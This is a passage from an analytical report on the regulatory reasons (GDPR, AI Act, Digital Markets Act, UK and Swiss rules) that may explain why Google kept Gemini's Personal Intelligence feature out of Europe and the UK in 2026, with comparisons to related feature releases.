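Under the purpose limitation rule in Article 5, a company must collect data for specified purposes and may not then use it in ways incompatible with them. In the example, the purpose is to get the woman to her appointment, and Gemini passes the clinic's address to Maps. Google says that data Gemini shares with its other services falls under its general privacy policy and may be used to improve products. Deleting the chat does not delete the data the other service received. The DMA has its own consent rule for combining data across services.

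Training is a further purpose for using personal data. Google can train on the full text of a short email that Gemini used for an answer, and appointment confirmations are usually short. Google relies on legitimate interests as its legal basis for improving its models. In a December 2024 opinion on AI models, the EDPB accepted that this basis can support training if the company passes the balancing test, but passing it does not remove the Article 9 prohibition on processing health data.

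For the Search version, Google also has human reviewers check a subset of the data that AI Mode processes from connected apps. It warns people not to connect apps containing personal or confidential information they would not want used for training or seen by a reviewer. Nearly every inbox contains some, so the advice is hard to follow. In Europe, the warning would not transfer Google's legal duties to the user.

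The opt-in switch was weak on this point in April because users could not connect Gmail without allowing training. Google could have launched in Europe with training on connected data turned off, which would have removed much of the difficulty. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR to make AI training on personal data easier, including when some sensitive data remains in the training set. Those changes were not yet law in April 2026, so Google could not rely on them.

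### Assessments and the regulator

Article 35 of the GDPR requires a company to write a data protection impact assessment before it starts processing that is likely to put people at high risk. The assessment must describe the processing, explain why it is necessary, and set out the risks and how the company will reduce them. The GDPR names large-scale use of health data as one case that requires an assessment. The regulators' guidelines list nine criteria, and processing that meets any two of them usually requires one. Personal Intelligence meets at least four: sensitive data, large scale, combined datasets and new technology. Google would therefore almost certainly need an assessment, even if users consented to the processing.

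Google had particular reason to be careful because Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) had opened an inquiry in September 2024 into whether the company was required to carry out such an assessment before using Europeans' data to develop PaLM 2, an earlier language model.

Article 36 requires a company to consult the regulator before it begins processing the data if the assessment shows a high risk that the company cannot reduce. The regulator then has eight weeks to reply, or 14 in complex cases, and can pause the deadline while it waits for information. If Google had applied on the day of the US launch, 14 January, the 14 weeks would have ended on 22 April. A consultation could therefore explain why the feature was not ready for Europe on 14 April. It is a weaker explanation for the exclusion still being in place at the end of November, unless the regulator paused the deadline or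 objected. No public evidence shows that Google asked for a consultation.

A company that finds it can control the risks does not need to consult anyone. The GDPR does not generally require approval in advance, so Google could have launched at its own risk. But the DPC can order a company to change or stop its processing, and can fine it up to 4% of worldwide turnover. Companies therefore often discuss products informally with the DPC before launch, as Google did with Bard in 2023.

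The DPC has this role because Google provides Gemini in the EEA and Switzerland through an Irish company, Google Ireland Limited. Under Article 56, the regulator in the country of a company's main EU establishment leads on its cross-border processing. The DPC has to share draft decisions with the other regulators concerned, who can object, and the EDPB settles disputes. In urgent cases, another regulator can act in its own country for up to three months. Under this arrangement, one unresolved question with the DPC can hold up a product in all 30 EEA countries. That fits the Personal Intelligence exclusion better than it fits AI Overviews, which Google launched in only some EU countries.

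### The UK and Switzerland

For UK users, Google names its American company, Google LLC, as responsible for their data. The DPC has no authority in the UK, so Google would have to satisfy the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) separately. The table compares the rules that matter most for the clinic example.

| | EEA | UK | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible company | Google Ireland | Google LLC | Google Ireland |
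| Regulator | DPC, as lead | ICO | Federal Data Protection and Information Commissioner |
| Legal basis | Always required | Always required | Required only if the processing would otherwise violate a person's rights |
| Health data | Prohibited without explicit consent or another listed exception | Same as the EEA | Allowed under the general rules, but any consent must be explicit |
| Time for prior consultation | 8 weeks, plus up to 6 | 8 weeks, plus up to 6 | 2 months, plus up to 1 |
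| Maximum fine | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | 250,000 Swiss francs, normally on the individual responsible |

The UK GDPR began as a copy of the EU law and keeps the same article numbers for the duties in the example. Parliament relaxed some of the rules in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, including those on automated decisions, but processing health data still requires explicit consent or another exception, so if the clinic email was an obstacle in Lyon, it was also one in Leeds. The UK's separate regulator matters more than the differences in the text, because Google could have launched there first if the ICO was satisfied and the DPC was not.

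Swiss law is the most permissive of the three. A private company does not need a legal basis for everything it does with personal data, as long as it follows principles such as proportionality and purpose limitation. Swiss rules alone therefore probably don't explain Switzerland's exclusion. A more practical explanation is that Google serves Switzerland through the same Irish company as the EEA and may not have wanted to build a separate version for about nine million people. This does not explain the UK's exclusion, because the company that provides Gemini there also provides it in Canada and Japan.

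### The October 2026 change on advertising

Google's privacy policy used to state without exception that the company did not base personalised ads on content from Drive, Gmail or Photos. On 16 October 2026, Google added an exception for users who choose to make this data available to Google services that support personalised ads. *Blink and you missed it* (Ghedin, 2026) compares the two versions. Google still does not use the data for ads by default, according to *Google makes a privacy policy exception to use your Gmail and Photos* (Sood, 2026). If someone disconnects an app, Search may keep information it has already saved.

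The change takes effect mainly through Search. Ten days later, Google still said it did not use Gemini chats to show ads. Dobler (2026), in *Google testet AI-Mode-Anzeigen mit Daten aus Gmail und Fotos*, reported on 17 October that Google was testing ads in AI Mode that use hints from Gmail, Calendar and Photos. The woman in the example would therefore be more likely to see such ads if she asked her question in AI Mode than in Gemini.

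*The ad exception for Gmail and Photos data in Google's privacy policy* (2026), by a Taiwan-based community site, examines how much data the exception covers. Google told Ars Technica that it would not base ads "directly" on a user's inbox or photo library, but said on its help page that Search may draw on summaries, excerpts and inferences from them, and that this "same info may be used to show you ads". Google also says it does not personalise ads based on health, so the clinic's email should not lead to ads for cancer treatment, though an ad for a car park beside the clinic would be harder to classify.

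It is not entirely clear where the change applies. Google's policy for Switzerland still contained the old promise in July. Hesse (2026), in *Google*, an article on the German site mobiFlip, reported on 26 October that the changed version was no longer online, but Google had probably not withdrawn it. Shah (2026), in *Don't want Google using your Gmail or Photos info for ads?*, treated the changed version as in force on 4 November, and Google's *Gemini features in Photos privacy hub* still included the exception on 22 November. Hesse may have encountered a broken link or a regional difference.

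The exception matters only where people can connect these apps to Search. On 1 November those places included Taiwan, Hong Kong, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, according to the Taiwanese site. There is no sign that Google was using Europeans' connected emails for ads. The site also found no public response from a data protection authority.

If Google made the same change in Europe, it would be hard to reconcile with purpose limitation. People who had connected Gmail to get better answers could now see ads based on it, unless they disconnected. Under the GDPR, consent to one purpose does not extend to another. In its Swiss policy, Google says it asks for consent to personalise ads and will not reduce users' rights without their explicit consent. In Europe, Google would need to ask users separately about ads, and those who refused should still get the feature. A user's consent would still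 not cover the sister, whose data could not be used for advertising at all under the EDPB's reasoning on silent parties.

The change came too late to explain the exclusion by itself, but people already knew it was possible. In a Fast Company Middle East article written before the change, Newman reported that Google was not using the feature's data for ads but would not guarantee that this would last. Lena Cohen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Newman it was "unacceptable" that it took a journalist's question to find out how users' emails might be linked to ad targeting. A regulator could reasonably have asked Google the same question in the spring, but nobody has shown that one did.

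### The AI Act

The AI Act applies in stages. By 14 April 2026, companies had to comply with its bans on certain practices and train their staff, as they had since February 2025. Providers of general-purpose models, such as Gemini 3, had faced further duties since August 2025.

The AI Act bans practices such as social scoring, seriously harmful manipulation, and using biometric data to deduce someone's religion or sexual orientation. These bans do not cover finding an appointment in an email, or sorting photos by face as long as the system does not use the faces to infer such traits.

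The duties for general-purpose models did apply to Google. It had to document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. For the most powerful models, it also had to assess serious risks, report incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties apply to the model regardless of which apps a user connects to it. Google was already offering Gemini in Europe, so withholding Personal Intelligence did not free it from any of them. The training summary is the duty most closely connected to Personal Intelligence, because companies must state in the Commission's template whether they trained on data from users of their services. Google would have to report training on email excerpts even if all the emails came from Americans.

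The AI Act reserves its high-risk category for AI used in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and for a list of uses in areas such as hiring, education, credit, policing and border control. Some uses on the list concern health, including emergency triage and health insurance pricing. FoxxeLabs claimed that Personal Intelligence was high-risk, but the list does not include a personal assistant that finds a clinic's address. Health data gets special protection under the GDPR, but handling it does not make a system high-risk under the AI Act.

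An email assistant does not become high-risk under the AI Act simply because it profiles its user. The Act exempts some systems on its list of high-risk uses if they do only minor tasks, but not if they profile people. This rule applies only to systems already on the list. Even if FoxxeLabs had been right about the high-risk category, the duties for listed uses were not due to apply until 2 August 2026, and the Commission had already proposed postponing them.

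A duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI system was also due to take effect in August. Google could easily meet it, because Gemini is openly an AI assistant. The Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models began on the same date.

The AI Act did not apply in the UK or Switzerland. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein adopt EU laws of this kind through the EEA Agreement, but they had probably not adopted the Act by April 2026. The GDPR has applied in all three since 2018.

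## What competition rules require of Google

Two articles of the DMA are relevant to Personal Intelligence. Article 5(2) restricts how Google may combine a person's data across its services, and Article 6(7) requires Google to give rival AI assistants the same access to Android that Gemini has. The DMA covers only services offered to people and businesses in the EU, so it cannot by itself explain why Google also left out the UK and Switzerland.

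Both articles apply to services that the European Commission has designated as core platform services. The Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) lists the eight Google services designated in September 2023: Search, Play, Maps, YouTube, Android, Chrome, Shopping and online advertising. Gmail, Photos and Gemini are not on the list. Gmail was large enough to qualify, but the Commission accepted Google's argument that it was not an important gateway between businesses and their customers.

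### Combining data across services

The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) forbids a gatekeeper from combining personal data from a designated service with data from its other services. It also forbids using personal data from a designated service in a separate service, or the reverse. Both practices are allowed if the user has been given a specific choice and has consented.

Consent means the same in the DMA as in the GDPR, but the DMA allows fewer other legal grounds. The only alternatives are a legal obligation, someone's vital interests and a public task, none of which fits a personal assistant. Google's usual basis for connected apps, the performance of a contract, is therefore not enough when data from a designated service is involved.

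Suppose the woman in Lyon asks Gemini to plan a weekend away. If Gemini reads only a hotel booking in her Gmail and last summer's pictures in Photos, it uses no designated service, and Article 5(2) does not apply. If it also uses the hiking videos she watched on YouTube and her searches for boots, Google is combining data from two designated services with her email and needs her specific consent for both.

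The answer changes if she asks in AI Mode, which is part of Google Search. Article 5(2) also covers data brought into a designated service, so Google would need her consent even to use data from Gmail and Photos there. The table applies the rule to each source.

| Source of data | Designated? | DMA consent to use it in the Gemini app | DMA consent to use it in AI Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search history | Yes | Needed | Not needed (same service) |
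| YouTube | Yes | Needed | Needed |
| Maps | Yes | Needed | Needed |
| Shopping | Yes | Needed | Needed |
| Gmail | No | Not needed by itself | Needed |
| Photos | No | Not needed by itself | Needed |

Google has one argument for a narrower reading. The ban on using data across services applies only to services that Google provides "separately", and Google's *About DMA & your linked services* says the company may share data to help users complete tasks "when two services are offered together". Google could argue that someone who connects YouTube to Gemini is using the two together. This argument might work for a simple request, such as finding a video the user watched last week. But the ban on combining data is not limited to services provided separately, and combining data is the main purpose of Personal Intelligence.

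### How linked services work

Google already has a consent system for Article 5(2). Since March 2024, it has asked users in the EU which of seven services they want to link: Search, YouTube, Chrome, Maps, Play, Shopping and advertising. They can link all, some or none of them.

Google's *EU Digital Markets Act (EU DMA) Compliance Report* (2025) says that Google treats each designated service as a separate store of data. Apart from exempt uses such as preventing fraud, a designated service must be linked before it can add the user's data to a common pool or read what other services have put there. Services that the Commission has not designated, including Photos, Gemini and Workspace (which contains Gmail), are in the pool from the start, and users outside Germany cannot take them out.

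Linked services could therefore technically support Personal Intelligence. If the woman in Lyon linked YouTube and Search in 2024, Google's systems already have a record that Gemini may receive data from both. It is less clear that she agreed to this use. Google's stated purposes are broad: personalising content and ads, maintaining and improving services, developing new ones, and understanding how people use them. Consent must be specific and informed, and when she linked the services, two years before Personal Intelligence existed, she could hardly have expected an AI model to draw conclusions about her from her viewing history.

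Under the DMA, Google must also wait a year after a user refuses consent before asking again for the same purpose. If Google says Personal Intelligence falls within the purposes people accepted in 2024, it cannot prompt anyone who refused those purposes in the past year. If it calls Personal Intelligence a new purpose, it can ask everyone, but it cannot rely on earlier consent. Asking everyone is safer, and Personal Intelligence already has a setup screen where users choose their apps.

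That screen would need some changes for Europe. The American version had a single "Search services" connection for three designated services (Search, Maps and Shopping), whereas in Europe Google asks users about each one separately. Google also told the Commission that its consent screens give equal weight to accepting and rejecting, so a "Connect all" button would need an equally prominent way to refuse.

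People who refuse must still get a usable service. The DMA's preamble calls for a "less personalised but equivalent alternative", which may be worse only where the missing data makes that unavoidable. In Google's example, a user who does not link Search and Maps can no longer save places from Search, but most other features keep working. For Personal Intelligence, Gemini would still have to answer questions without the user's YouTube history, as it already does for Americans who leave YouTube unconnected.

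In April 2025, the Commission fined Meta €200 million under this rule for making Facebook and Instagram users choose between accepting personalised ads based on combined data and paying for a subscription. The maximum fine under the DMA is 10% of worldwide turnover, compared with 4% under the GDPR.

A European consent screen would have to satisfy both the DMA and the GDPR. The Commission and the EDPB published draft joint guidelines on how the two laws fit together in October 2025. The Commission still called them a draft in July 2026, so Google had no final guidance when it excluded Europe in April. The DMA itself sets out the basic relationship. It uses the GDPR's definition of consent and requires gatekeepers to comply with the GDPR when they carry out their DMA duties. One screen could serve both laws if it named the services and the purpose. But agreeing to link YouTube would not be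 the explicit consent that Google would need for the clinic's email.

Article 5(2) therefore gives Google a reason to build a different European version, which takes time, but it does not prevent a launch. It also explains less of the exclusion than some observers assumed. In most of the EU, Google could have released a version of the Gemini feature that connected only Gmail and Photos, without asking for DMA consent. AI Mode started in the US with only those two apps, so Google evidently considered them enough for a useful product. Google did not offer even this version in Europe, which suggests another obstacle, such as the GDPR's rules on sensitive data or a reluctance to maintain a reduced version.

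### Germany's additional rule

Gmail is less exempt in Germany. In October 2023, the Federal Cartel Office, the national competition authority, accepted commitments from Google on more than 25 services that the Commission had not designated, including Gmail. Google agreed to give users a free and specific choice before combining data across those services. A connection between Gmail and Gemini that falls outside Article 5(2) in France could therefore need separate consent in Germany.

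Google seems to have dealt with part of this by not sharing the data. Its list of services that are always linked applies to the EEA "excluding Germany", and Google says in its compliance report that it added a line to its consent screens stating that some services cannot be linked in Germany. If Gmail or Gemini is one of them, Google would have to create that link before launching Personal Intelligence there. That would give Google a reason to launch later in Germany, but not to exclude the other 29 EEA countries.

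### Opening Android to rival assistants

Article 6(7) requires Google to let competing companies use, free of charge, the hardware and software features that its own services reach through Android. Google may take measures to protect the integrity of the system, but only if they are strictly necessary and proportionate. The European Commission says about 60% of mobile users in Europe have an Android device. It found that many key features were almost exclusively available to Gemini.

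*Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (Scott Morton, 2026), a paper for the Brussels think tank Bruegel, explains how one of these restrictions worked. An Android component called AppSearch lets an assistant search data from many apps in one place. Google limited access to the default assistant, a role only one app can hold at a time. A user could install a rival assistant, but it could not use AppSearch alongside Gemini.

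Three months into the proceedings it had opened in January, the Commission published draft measures on 27 April 2026, about two weeks after the global expansion of Personal Intelligence. The European Commission's *Consultation on the proposed measures for interoperability with Google Android* (2026) groups them under four headings:

- Invocation: starting an assistant with a wake word or a button.
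- Context: reading data from apps, the screen and sensors.
- Actions: carrying out tasks in other apps and changing settings.
- Resources: using the phone's processing power and built-in AI models.

Scott Morton strongly supported the draft. She compared Google's treatment of Gemini with its conduct in search, where an American court found that it had illegally maintained a monopoly, partly by paying for default placement. Rivals then lacked the queries they needed to improve. She argued that the same could happen quickly with AI assistants, and that setting rules early would work better than a decade-long competition case. She also expected the measures to attract AI companies to Europe, because those companies would be guaranteed a way to reach Android users.

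The American technology policy think tank ITIF (2026) objected that the Commission was using Android's designation to regulate AI services it had not designated. It said competition was already strong, citing Perplexity, whose AI assistant comes preloaded on Samsung phones and has its own wake phrase. It also warned that Google would have less reason to innovate if rivals could use the results for free.

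The final decision of 16 July gave Google more time than the draft, which had set many deadlines for January 2027. Google must make the changes in Android 18, by 1 August 2027 at the latest. It has another year to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at the same time. The decision is legally binding, but Google can challenge it in court, and the Commission cannot impose fines in this kind of procedure.

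For five of the 11 features, including reading data stored by apps and acting inside them, Google may admit only assistants that pass a certification process. It must publish draft terms by 1 February 2027 and accept applications from 1 May, with four weeks to assess each one. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis, criticises this part of the decision, pointing out that rivals need these features most and that some criteria, such as "advanced reasoning capabilities", are hard to test. In an earlier decision on Apple, the Commission had said that a gatekeeper should not decide which companies benefit.

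Despite this concession, Google said the requirements "risk undermining vital privacy and security guardrails", according to MacRumors. Google did not say what it would do next.

### Would Personal Intelligence give rivals more access?

Article 6(7) is based on parity, so Google may have to offer its competitors each new thing that Gemini can do on a European phone. If that applied to Personal Intelligence, Google would have a commercial reason to keep it out of the EU.

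Daring Fireball's *Guidance to Google for AI Interoperability on Android* (2026), a critical commentary on the July decision, interprets the duty very broadly, as requiring Google to give rivals access to all the information in its own apps that Gemini can use. It predicts that new AI features built into Android will arrive in the EU late or never, because Google will not delay them elsewhere while it builds access for competitors.

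Some of the Commission's wording supports this reading. Apple's (2026) response to the draft quotes a passage that would have let other companies "access, find, and process data from Alphabet's services" as effectively as Gemini can. The European Commission's summary of the final decision names eight Google apps that rivals will be able to work with: Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Docs, Maps, YouTube, Messages and Phone. When Google adds a function to one of the 11 features, rivals must get it at the same time. One of the Commission's examples is an assistant that finds a flight number in the user's email when their partner asks about it in a message, which is close to what Google advertises for Personal Intelligence.

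Apple made the main legal argument against such a broad duty. Article 6(7) covers features "accessed or controlled via" the operating system. Apple argued that if Gemini reaches Gmail entirely through Google's servers, Android plays no part and rivals have no right to an equivalent. Apple has an interest in this argument, since it was in a dispute with the Commission over Siri and a broad reading could later apply to iPhones. But the argument follows the text closely, and it fits Personal Intelligence well because the feature uses data in a person's Google account and works on the web and on iPhones, where Android is not involved.

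The final decision seems somewhat closer to Apple's position than the draft was. The Commission says rivals will reach the eight apps through "operating system-level integration channels", which is narrower than the draft's reference to data from Google's services. Wolters Kluwer reports that the decision kept and renamed the draft's section on Google's own apps, but the Commission's summary places those apps under on-device integration. The list of eight apps also leaves out Photos and Search history, two of the four main sources for Personal Intelligence.

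Rivals would get access to data and functions, but nothing in the Commission's summary requires Google to share its technology for interpreting them, such as the retrieval engine that picks out relevant emails, or the conclusions Gemini draws from those emails. Launching Personal Intelligence would mostly improve what Gemini does with data it can already access through the older connected apps.

Competitors have another legal route to some of the data. Article 6(9) of the DMA gives users the right to pass their data from designated services to another company, continuously and in real time. The maker of a rival assistant can therefore request a user's Search and YouTube history, with that user's permission, whether or not Google offers Personal Intelligence in Europe.

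The broad reading is most convincing for a version built into Android. For example, Gemini might read the woman's email in the background and suggest a reply while she types in a messaging app. The decision treats this kind of assistance as a feature that Google must share, so adding it would probably give rivals something new. A version that only answers questions on a website probably would not. Google could have withheld only the Android version from Europeans, but it withheld both, so Article 6(7) is a weak explanation for the exclusion as a whole.

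Google's obligations would change if the Commission designated Gemini itself. The DMA lists virtual assistants as a type of core platform service, and its definition, software that answers questions and gives access to other services, appears to fit Gemini. The Commission presumes that a service is an important gateway if it has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU, and it can also designate smaller services after an investigation. After designation, Google would need users' consent under the DMA to connect even Gmail and Photos. Apple's argument would also be much weaker, because Article 6(7) applies to features reached through a designated assistant as well as through an operating system. A popular feature like Personal Intelligence could make designation more likely, although nothing public suggests that Google considered this in April.

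### Outside the EU

The DMA applies to users in the "Union". Like the AI Act, it probably did not yet apply in Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein in April 2026. This may make little difference in practice, because Google appears to have built one system for all 30 EEA countries. It treats signed-out users with an internet address in the EEA as having refused consent, and its list of always-linked services also refers to the EEA as a whole.

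The UK has a separate regime for large digital companies. In October 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave Google "strategic market status" in general search, and later that month in mobile platforms, which include Android. The search designation covers AI Overviews and AI Mode but not the Gemini assistant. The CMA said it would keep that under review.

This status allows the CMA to write rules for Google but does not itself impose any. The CMA's first proposals for search, in January 2026, covered fair ranking, choice screens, data portability and publishers' control over how Google uses their content in AI answers. They included no equivalent of Article 5(2). The CMA could use the mobile designation to require Google to give rival assistants access to Android, but it had not done so when Google excluded the UK from Personal Intelligence.

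Switzerland has a general competition law but no counterpart to the DMA. Google could therefore have launched the Gemini version of Personal Intelligence there without the consent screens it would need in the EU.

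## What reached European and UK users after April 2026

Personal Intelligence had not reached the EEA, Switzerland or the UK by 5 December 2026, almost eight months after Google opened it to most of the world. In that time, Google gave British users several related features, including one that remembers past conversations and one that prepares food orders in other companies' apps. EU users probably got the memory feature too.

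### No launch by December

The best evidence that the exclusion continued is Google's product page, which still listed the EEA, Switzerland, the UK and Nigeria as exceptions on 28 November. The list stayed the same, but Europeans missed more as the year went on because Google was expanding the feature. By September it was already building other products on it, and a copy of the page from that month shows Google promising that Gemini would draw on more of a user's apps "in the coming months".

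One of these was Daily Brief, a morning summary of priorities from a user's email, calendar and chats. Google described it as powered by Personal Intelligence when it began releasing it to US subscribers on 19 May. When Google added Personal Intelligence to Gemini Live in August, it left unclear whether Europeans could use it there. Google's page suggests they could not, because it excluded Europe from Personal Intelligence as a whole and made no exception for Live. In September, TNW drew the same conclusion from the exclusion of Google's Spark agent, but this is weaker evidence because Spark is a different product.

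Google brought the feature to cars on 20 October, and a footnote to its announcement excluded the same four markets. WinFuture's *Daten beim Fahren* (2026) said German readers would have to do without it for now. Hall's *Android Auto just got more intelligent* (2026) attributed the gaps to "regulatory hurdles", but this was the reporter's description, not Google's. Since November 2025, Gemini in Android Auto has been able to find information in a driver's email, so a driver who hears an answer drawn from Gmail is not necessarily using Personal Intelligence.

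Seyfferth (2026) reported in *Google verknüpft AI Mode mit Wallet und Drive* on 26 November that Google had also extended the version in AI Mode, which could now use data from Google Wallet and Google Drive, and that Germany was not on the list of supported countries. This is weaker evidence than the product page because it concerns only one of the 32 excluded European countries. Google could also have left Germany off the list because it had not got to it yet, whereas the product page lists Europe as an exception, which Google had to do deliberately.

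Google could have launched the feature quietly in the week after 28 November, but that is unlikely, since it had announced every earlier expansion.

### The reported launch in May

In May, the phone website Nokiapoweruser reported that Google had "officially started rolling out" Personal Intelligence in Europe, but its article describes Memories, a feature that lets Gemini remember earlier conversations. The article defines Personal Intelligence as a memory system and quotes a message from Google that begins "Gemini remembers your past chats". It mentions connected services only when it discusses an agent that Google had not yet released. The report is therefore not evidence that the exclusion ended after about a month.

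The site was therefore wrong about Personal Intelligence, but it may have been right that Memories had arrived in the EU. Google does not seem to have announced an EU launch. However, on 30 April it changed the Gemini notice to lift the restriction on past chats for the EEA and Switzerland as well as the UK, which a UK launch alone would not have required. EU users therefore probably got Memories in May or soon afterwards, though the date comes from one small website.

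Google announced the British launch on 29 April, 15 days after the global expansion of Personal Intelligence. PPC Land, a trade site for digital marketers, reported that Google gave a first version of the feature to paying subscribers in February 2025 and a broader one to more users that August. British users waited eight and a half months for the broader version.

Memories was on by default in the UK, so, as PPC Land pointed out, people who never look at their settings would have it. This is hard to reconcile with Google's choice of consent as its legal basis for Memory. The UK GDPR requires a clear affirmative act for consent, and leaving on a switch that Google has already turned on is not one. Google may have asked users separately in the app, but it did not mention doing so in its post.

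On the same day, Google gave British users tools for importing their memories and chat history from rival assistants. It had introduced them elsewhere on 26 March, so British users waited less than five weeks for them.

### Other releases

The table lists the main related releases from late April onwards. "Not included" means that Google did not cover the EU in that announcement.

| Date in 2026 | Feature | Where Google released it | UK | EU |
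|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 April | Memories | UK | Yes | Not included |
| May | Memories | Europe, according to one website | Already available | Probably |
| 19 May | Daily Brief | US | No | No |
| 14 July | Gemini in Chrome, on desktop | UK | Yes | Not included |
| July | Spark | More than 160 countries | No | No |
| 20 October | Personal Intelligence in cars | Outside the four excluded markets | No | No |
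| 10 November | Phone task automation (beta) | UK, India and Japan | Yes | Not included |
| 3 December | Tasks, formerly Spark | 184 more markets | No | No |

Google continued to release other Gemini products in Europe. It released its Gemini app for Mac computers worldwide on 15 April, the day after it excluded Europe from Personal Intelligence. It also released new models to all users simultaneously, including Gemini 3.5 Flash in May and 3.6 Flash in July. A new model changes how well Gemini answers but does not give it more access to a person's email or photos.

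Gemini in Chrome is the British release closest to Personal Intelligence. *We're expanding Gemini in Chrome to users in the U.K* (Dsilva, 2026) announced that British users could ask Gemini to summarise a page or compare several tabs. They could also schedule meetings in Calendar, check places in Maps, draft emails in Gmail and ask about YouTube videos, all without leaving the page. Gemini could also remember context from earlier conversations. American users had received a similar version on 28 January, five and a half months earlier.

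Someone in Leeds could therefore have an assistant that remembered them and worked with their Gmail. Dsilva did not mention Personal Intelligence. In all the examples the user asks for help with a particular app, whereas with Personal Intelligence, Gemini selects which sources to search. Dsilva's list of apps also leaves out Photos and Search history.

The November release gave British users an agent. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can now use food and ride apps*, explains that Gemini can use other Android apps inside a virtual phone to prepare a food order, a ride or a restaurant booking. The user confirms the final order. The beta was open to adults with a Pixel 10, Pixel 11 or Galaxy S26. Google calls this group of Android features "Gemini Intelligence", which is easy to confuse with Personal Intelligence.

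Spark can do more than the phone agent, which can order dinner. According to TNW, Spark can use Chrome, saved passwords and accounts the user is logged into, for example to arrange a viewing or start booking a flight, though a person must approve any payment. Google also described it as handling complex work across Workspace. The UK got the phone agent but not Spark, which works across a person's Google account. This suggests that Google was not withholding agents in general from the UK, and that access to account data may have made the difference. The comparison is imperfect because the phone agent ran on only a few expensive phones, which may have made it easier to test.

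### Tasks and Woodward's remark

Until December, free users could use Tasks, formerly Spark, only in Australia, Canada, India, Japan, South Korea and the US. Simons reported on 3 December that Google had added 184 markets. Spark had already reached more than 160 countries in July, but that release was most likely for subscribers and the December one for everyone.

*Gemini Tasks Is Now Free in 190 Countries* (Kowalski, 2026) confirmed that the UK and the EU were still missing. Google's total must include territories that are not independent states, because the United Nations has only 193 members and the EEA, Switzerland and the UK account for 32 of them.

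In a follow-up to the announcement on X, Woodward wrote of Tasks, "We're hoping to enable it for Europe next… stay tuned!" He gave no date, did not mention Personal Intelligence, and did not say why Europe had to wait. Woodward credited new Gemini models for the expansion, which suggests that technical limits had held Tasks back in at least some of the 184 markets. That does not explain the delay in Europe, where Google was already offering its new models.

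The remark is still somewhat relevant. To release Tasks in Europe with its usual access to Gmail and Drive, Google would have to decide how to handle health information and other people's messages, as it would for Personal Intelligence. It could avoid some of these decisions by giving Europeans a version that reads only what the user points it to. A European launch of Tasks would make a launch of Personal Intelligence more likely, but how much more would depend on the version Google released.

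### What the excluded countries have in common

The laws that observers blamed for the exclusion apply in different places, so the list of excluded countries helps to test each explanation. The DMA and the AI Act fit the list badly because neither covers the UK or Switzerland. Data protection law fits better, although Swiss law is more permissive.

Nigeria's Data Protection Act of 2023 resembles the GDPR in requiring a legal basis for processing personal data and giving extra protection to sensitive data. In 2024, Nigeria's competition authority fined Meta $220 million, partly for sharing Nigerians' data without their authorisation. A company might well hesitate to release a feature there that combines data from several services, but there is no direct evidence that this was Google's reason for excluding Nigeria.

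Google did not list Brazil or Serbia as exceptions, although both modelled their privacy laws on the GDPR. Lower penalties may explain why. Brazil caps each fine at 50 million reais, roughly $9 million, and Serbia's maximum is far lower, whereas the limit in the EEA and the UK rises with a company's turnover. But this does not explain the exclusion of Switzerland, where fines are also small.

Google excluded the same four markets from Personal Intelligence in the Gemini app, from Spark and from the version for cars. This would be strong evidence of a common legal obstacle if Google had assessed each product separately. But it may have made one decision and copied the list, particularly for the car version, which is the same feature on another screen.

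### What the UK's earlier access suggests

Google does not always treat the UK as part of Europe, and has prepared some British releases without waiting for the EU. It announced Memories and Gemini in Chrome for the UK alone, and included the UK but no EU country when it extended phone task automation.

The DMA would explain a difference between the UK and the EU better for phone task automation than for any other feature. Gemini operates other apps through Android, and the Commission's July decision requires Google to open that kind of access to rivals in the EU but not in the UK. This may have given Google a reason to release the feature in the UK first, but Google had released it in so few countries that its absence from the EU may be weak evidence of the DMA's effect.

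British users were still waiting for Personal Intelligence in December, almost 11 months after the American launch. If it had followed the same timetable as the broader version of Memories, it would have reached them around the end of September. If the DMA had been the main obstacle, Google would probably have released Personal Intelligence in Britain first too, since it already had an English version.

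This makes it more likely that the obstacle also exists in the UK, and data protection is the obvious candidate. The features that did reach Britain also narrow down what the obstacle might be. Google let Gemini remember British users' conversations and work in their Gmail when asked, but did not yet let it search several years of email, photos and viewing history on its own initiative and draw conclusions from them. That kind of search is more likely to turn up health information or details about other people that the user did not ask for.

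A technical or commercial reason could produce the same pattern. Google may have released the simpler features first because they needed less work, and left the most complicated one until last. But it released Personal Intelligence in many other countries at once, so any additional work must have been specific to the excluded markets.

### Did Google group these markets for convenience?

Google may have excluded the UK and Switzerland simply because it often manages them together with the EEA. In that case, a problem under EU law alone could have delayed all three, and the UK's exclusion would be weak evidence of the cause. The March footnote on memory imports, which named the same three markets, supports this explanation.

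Convenience is a good explanation for Switzerland, which Google serves through its Irish company, but a poor one for Nigeria, which Google does not normally group with Europe and must have added for a reason. Google also seems to have dropped South Korea and Australia from the list in the spring, which suggests it reviewed at least some countries individually.

Google may have wanted to build one consent process for Europe and the UK and launch in both at about the same time. The release of Memories gives this some support, because EU users probably got that feature within weeks of the UK launch. If Google follows the same pattern, it might release Personal Intelligence in the UK slightly before the EU, with much the same consent screens.

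Google had treated the UK separately from the EU whenever that suited it, and it had nearly eight months after April to do so again. The convenience of treating them together could easily explain why Google left the UK out on the first day. It is a weaker explanation for why the UK was still excluded in December, by which time Google had included it in three other releases.

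## Comparable delays whose causes are known

Google has not explained why it kept Personal Intelligence out of Europe, but companies and regulators have explained some similar delays. Google's chatbot Bard was delayed in the EU in 2023 because a privacy regulator had questions about it. Meta held back its assistant, Meta AI, during a dispute over training data, and Apple blamed the EU's Digital Markets Act when it withheld its rebuilt Siri in 2026. The 2025 delay of a ChatGPT memory feature is less well explained, but the feature resembles Personal Intelligence and OpenAI excluded the same European countries.

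| Product | US release | EU release | Delay | Stated cause | What changed for the EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bard | March 2023 | 13 July 2023 | About 4 months | Questions from the Irish regulator | More transparency and new user controls |
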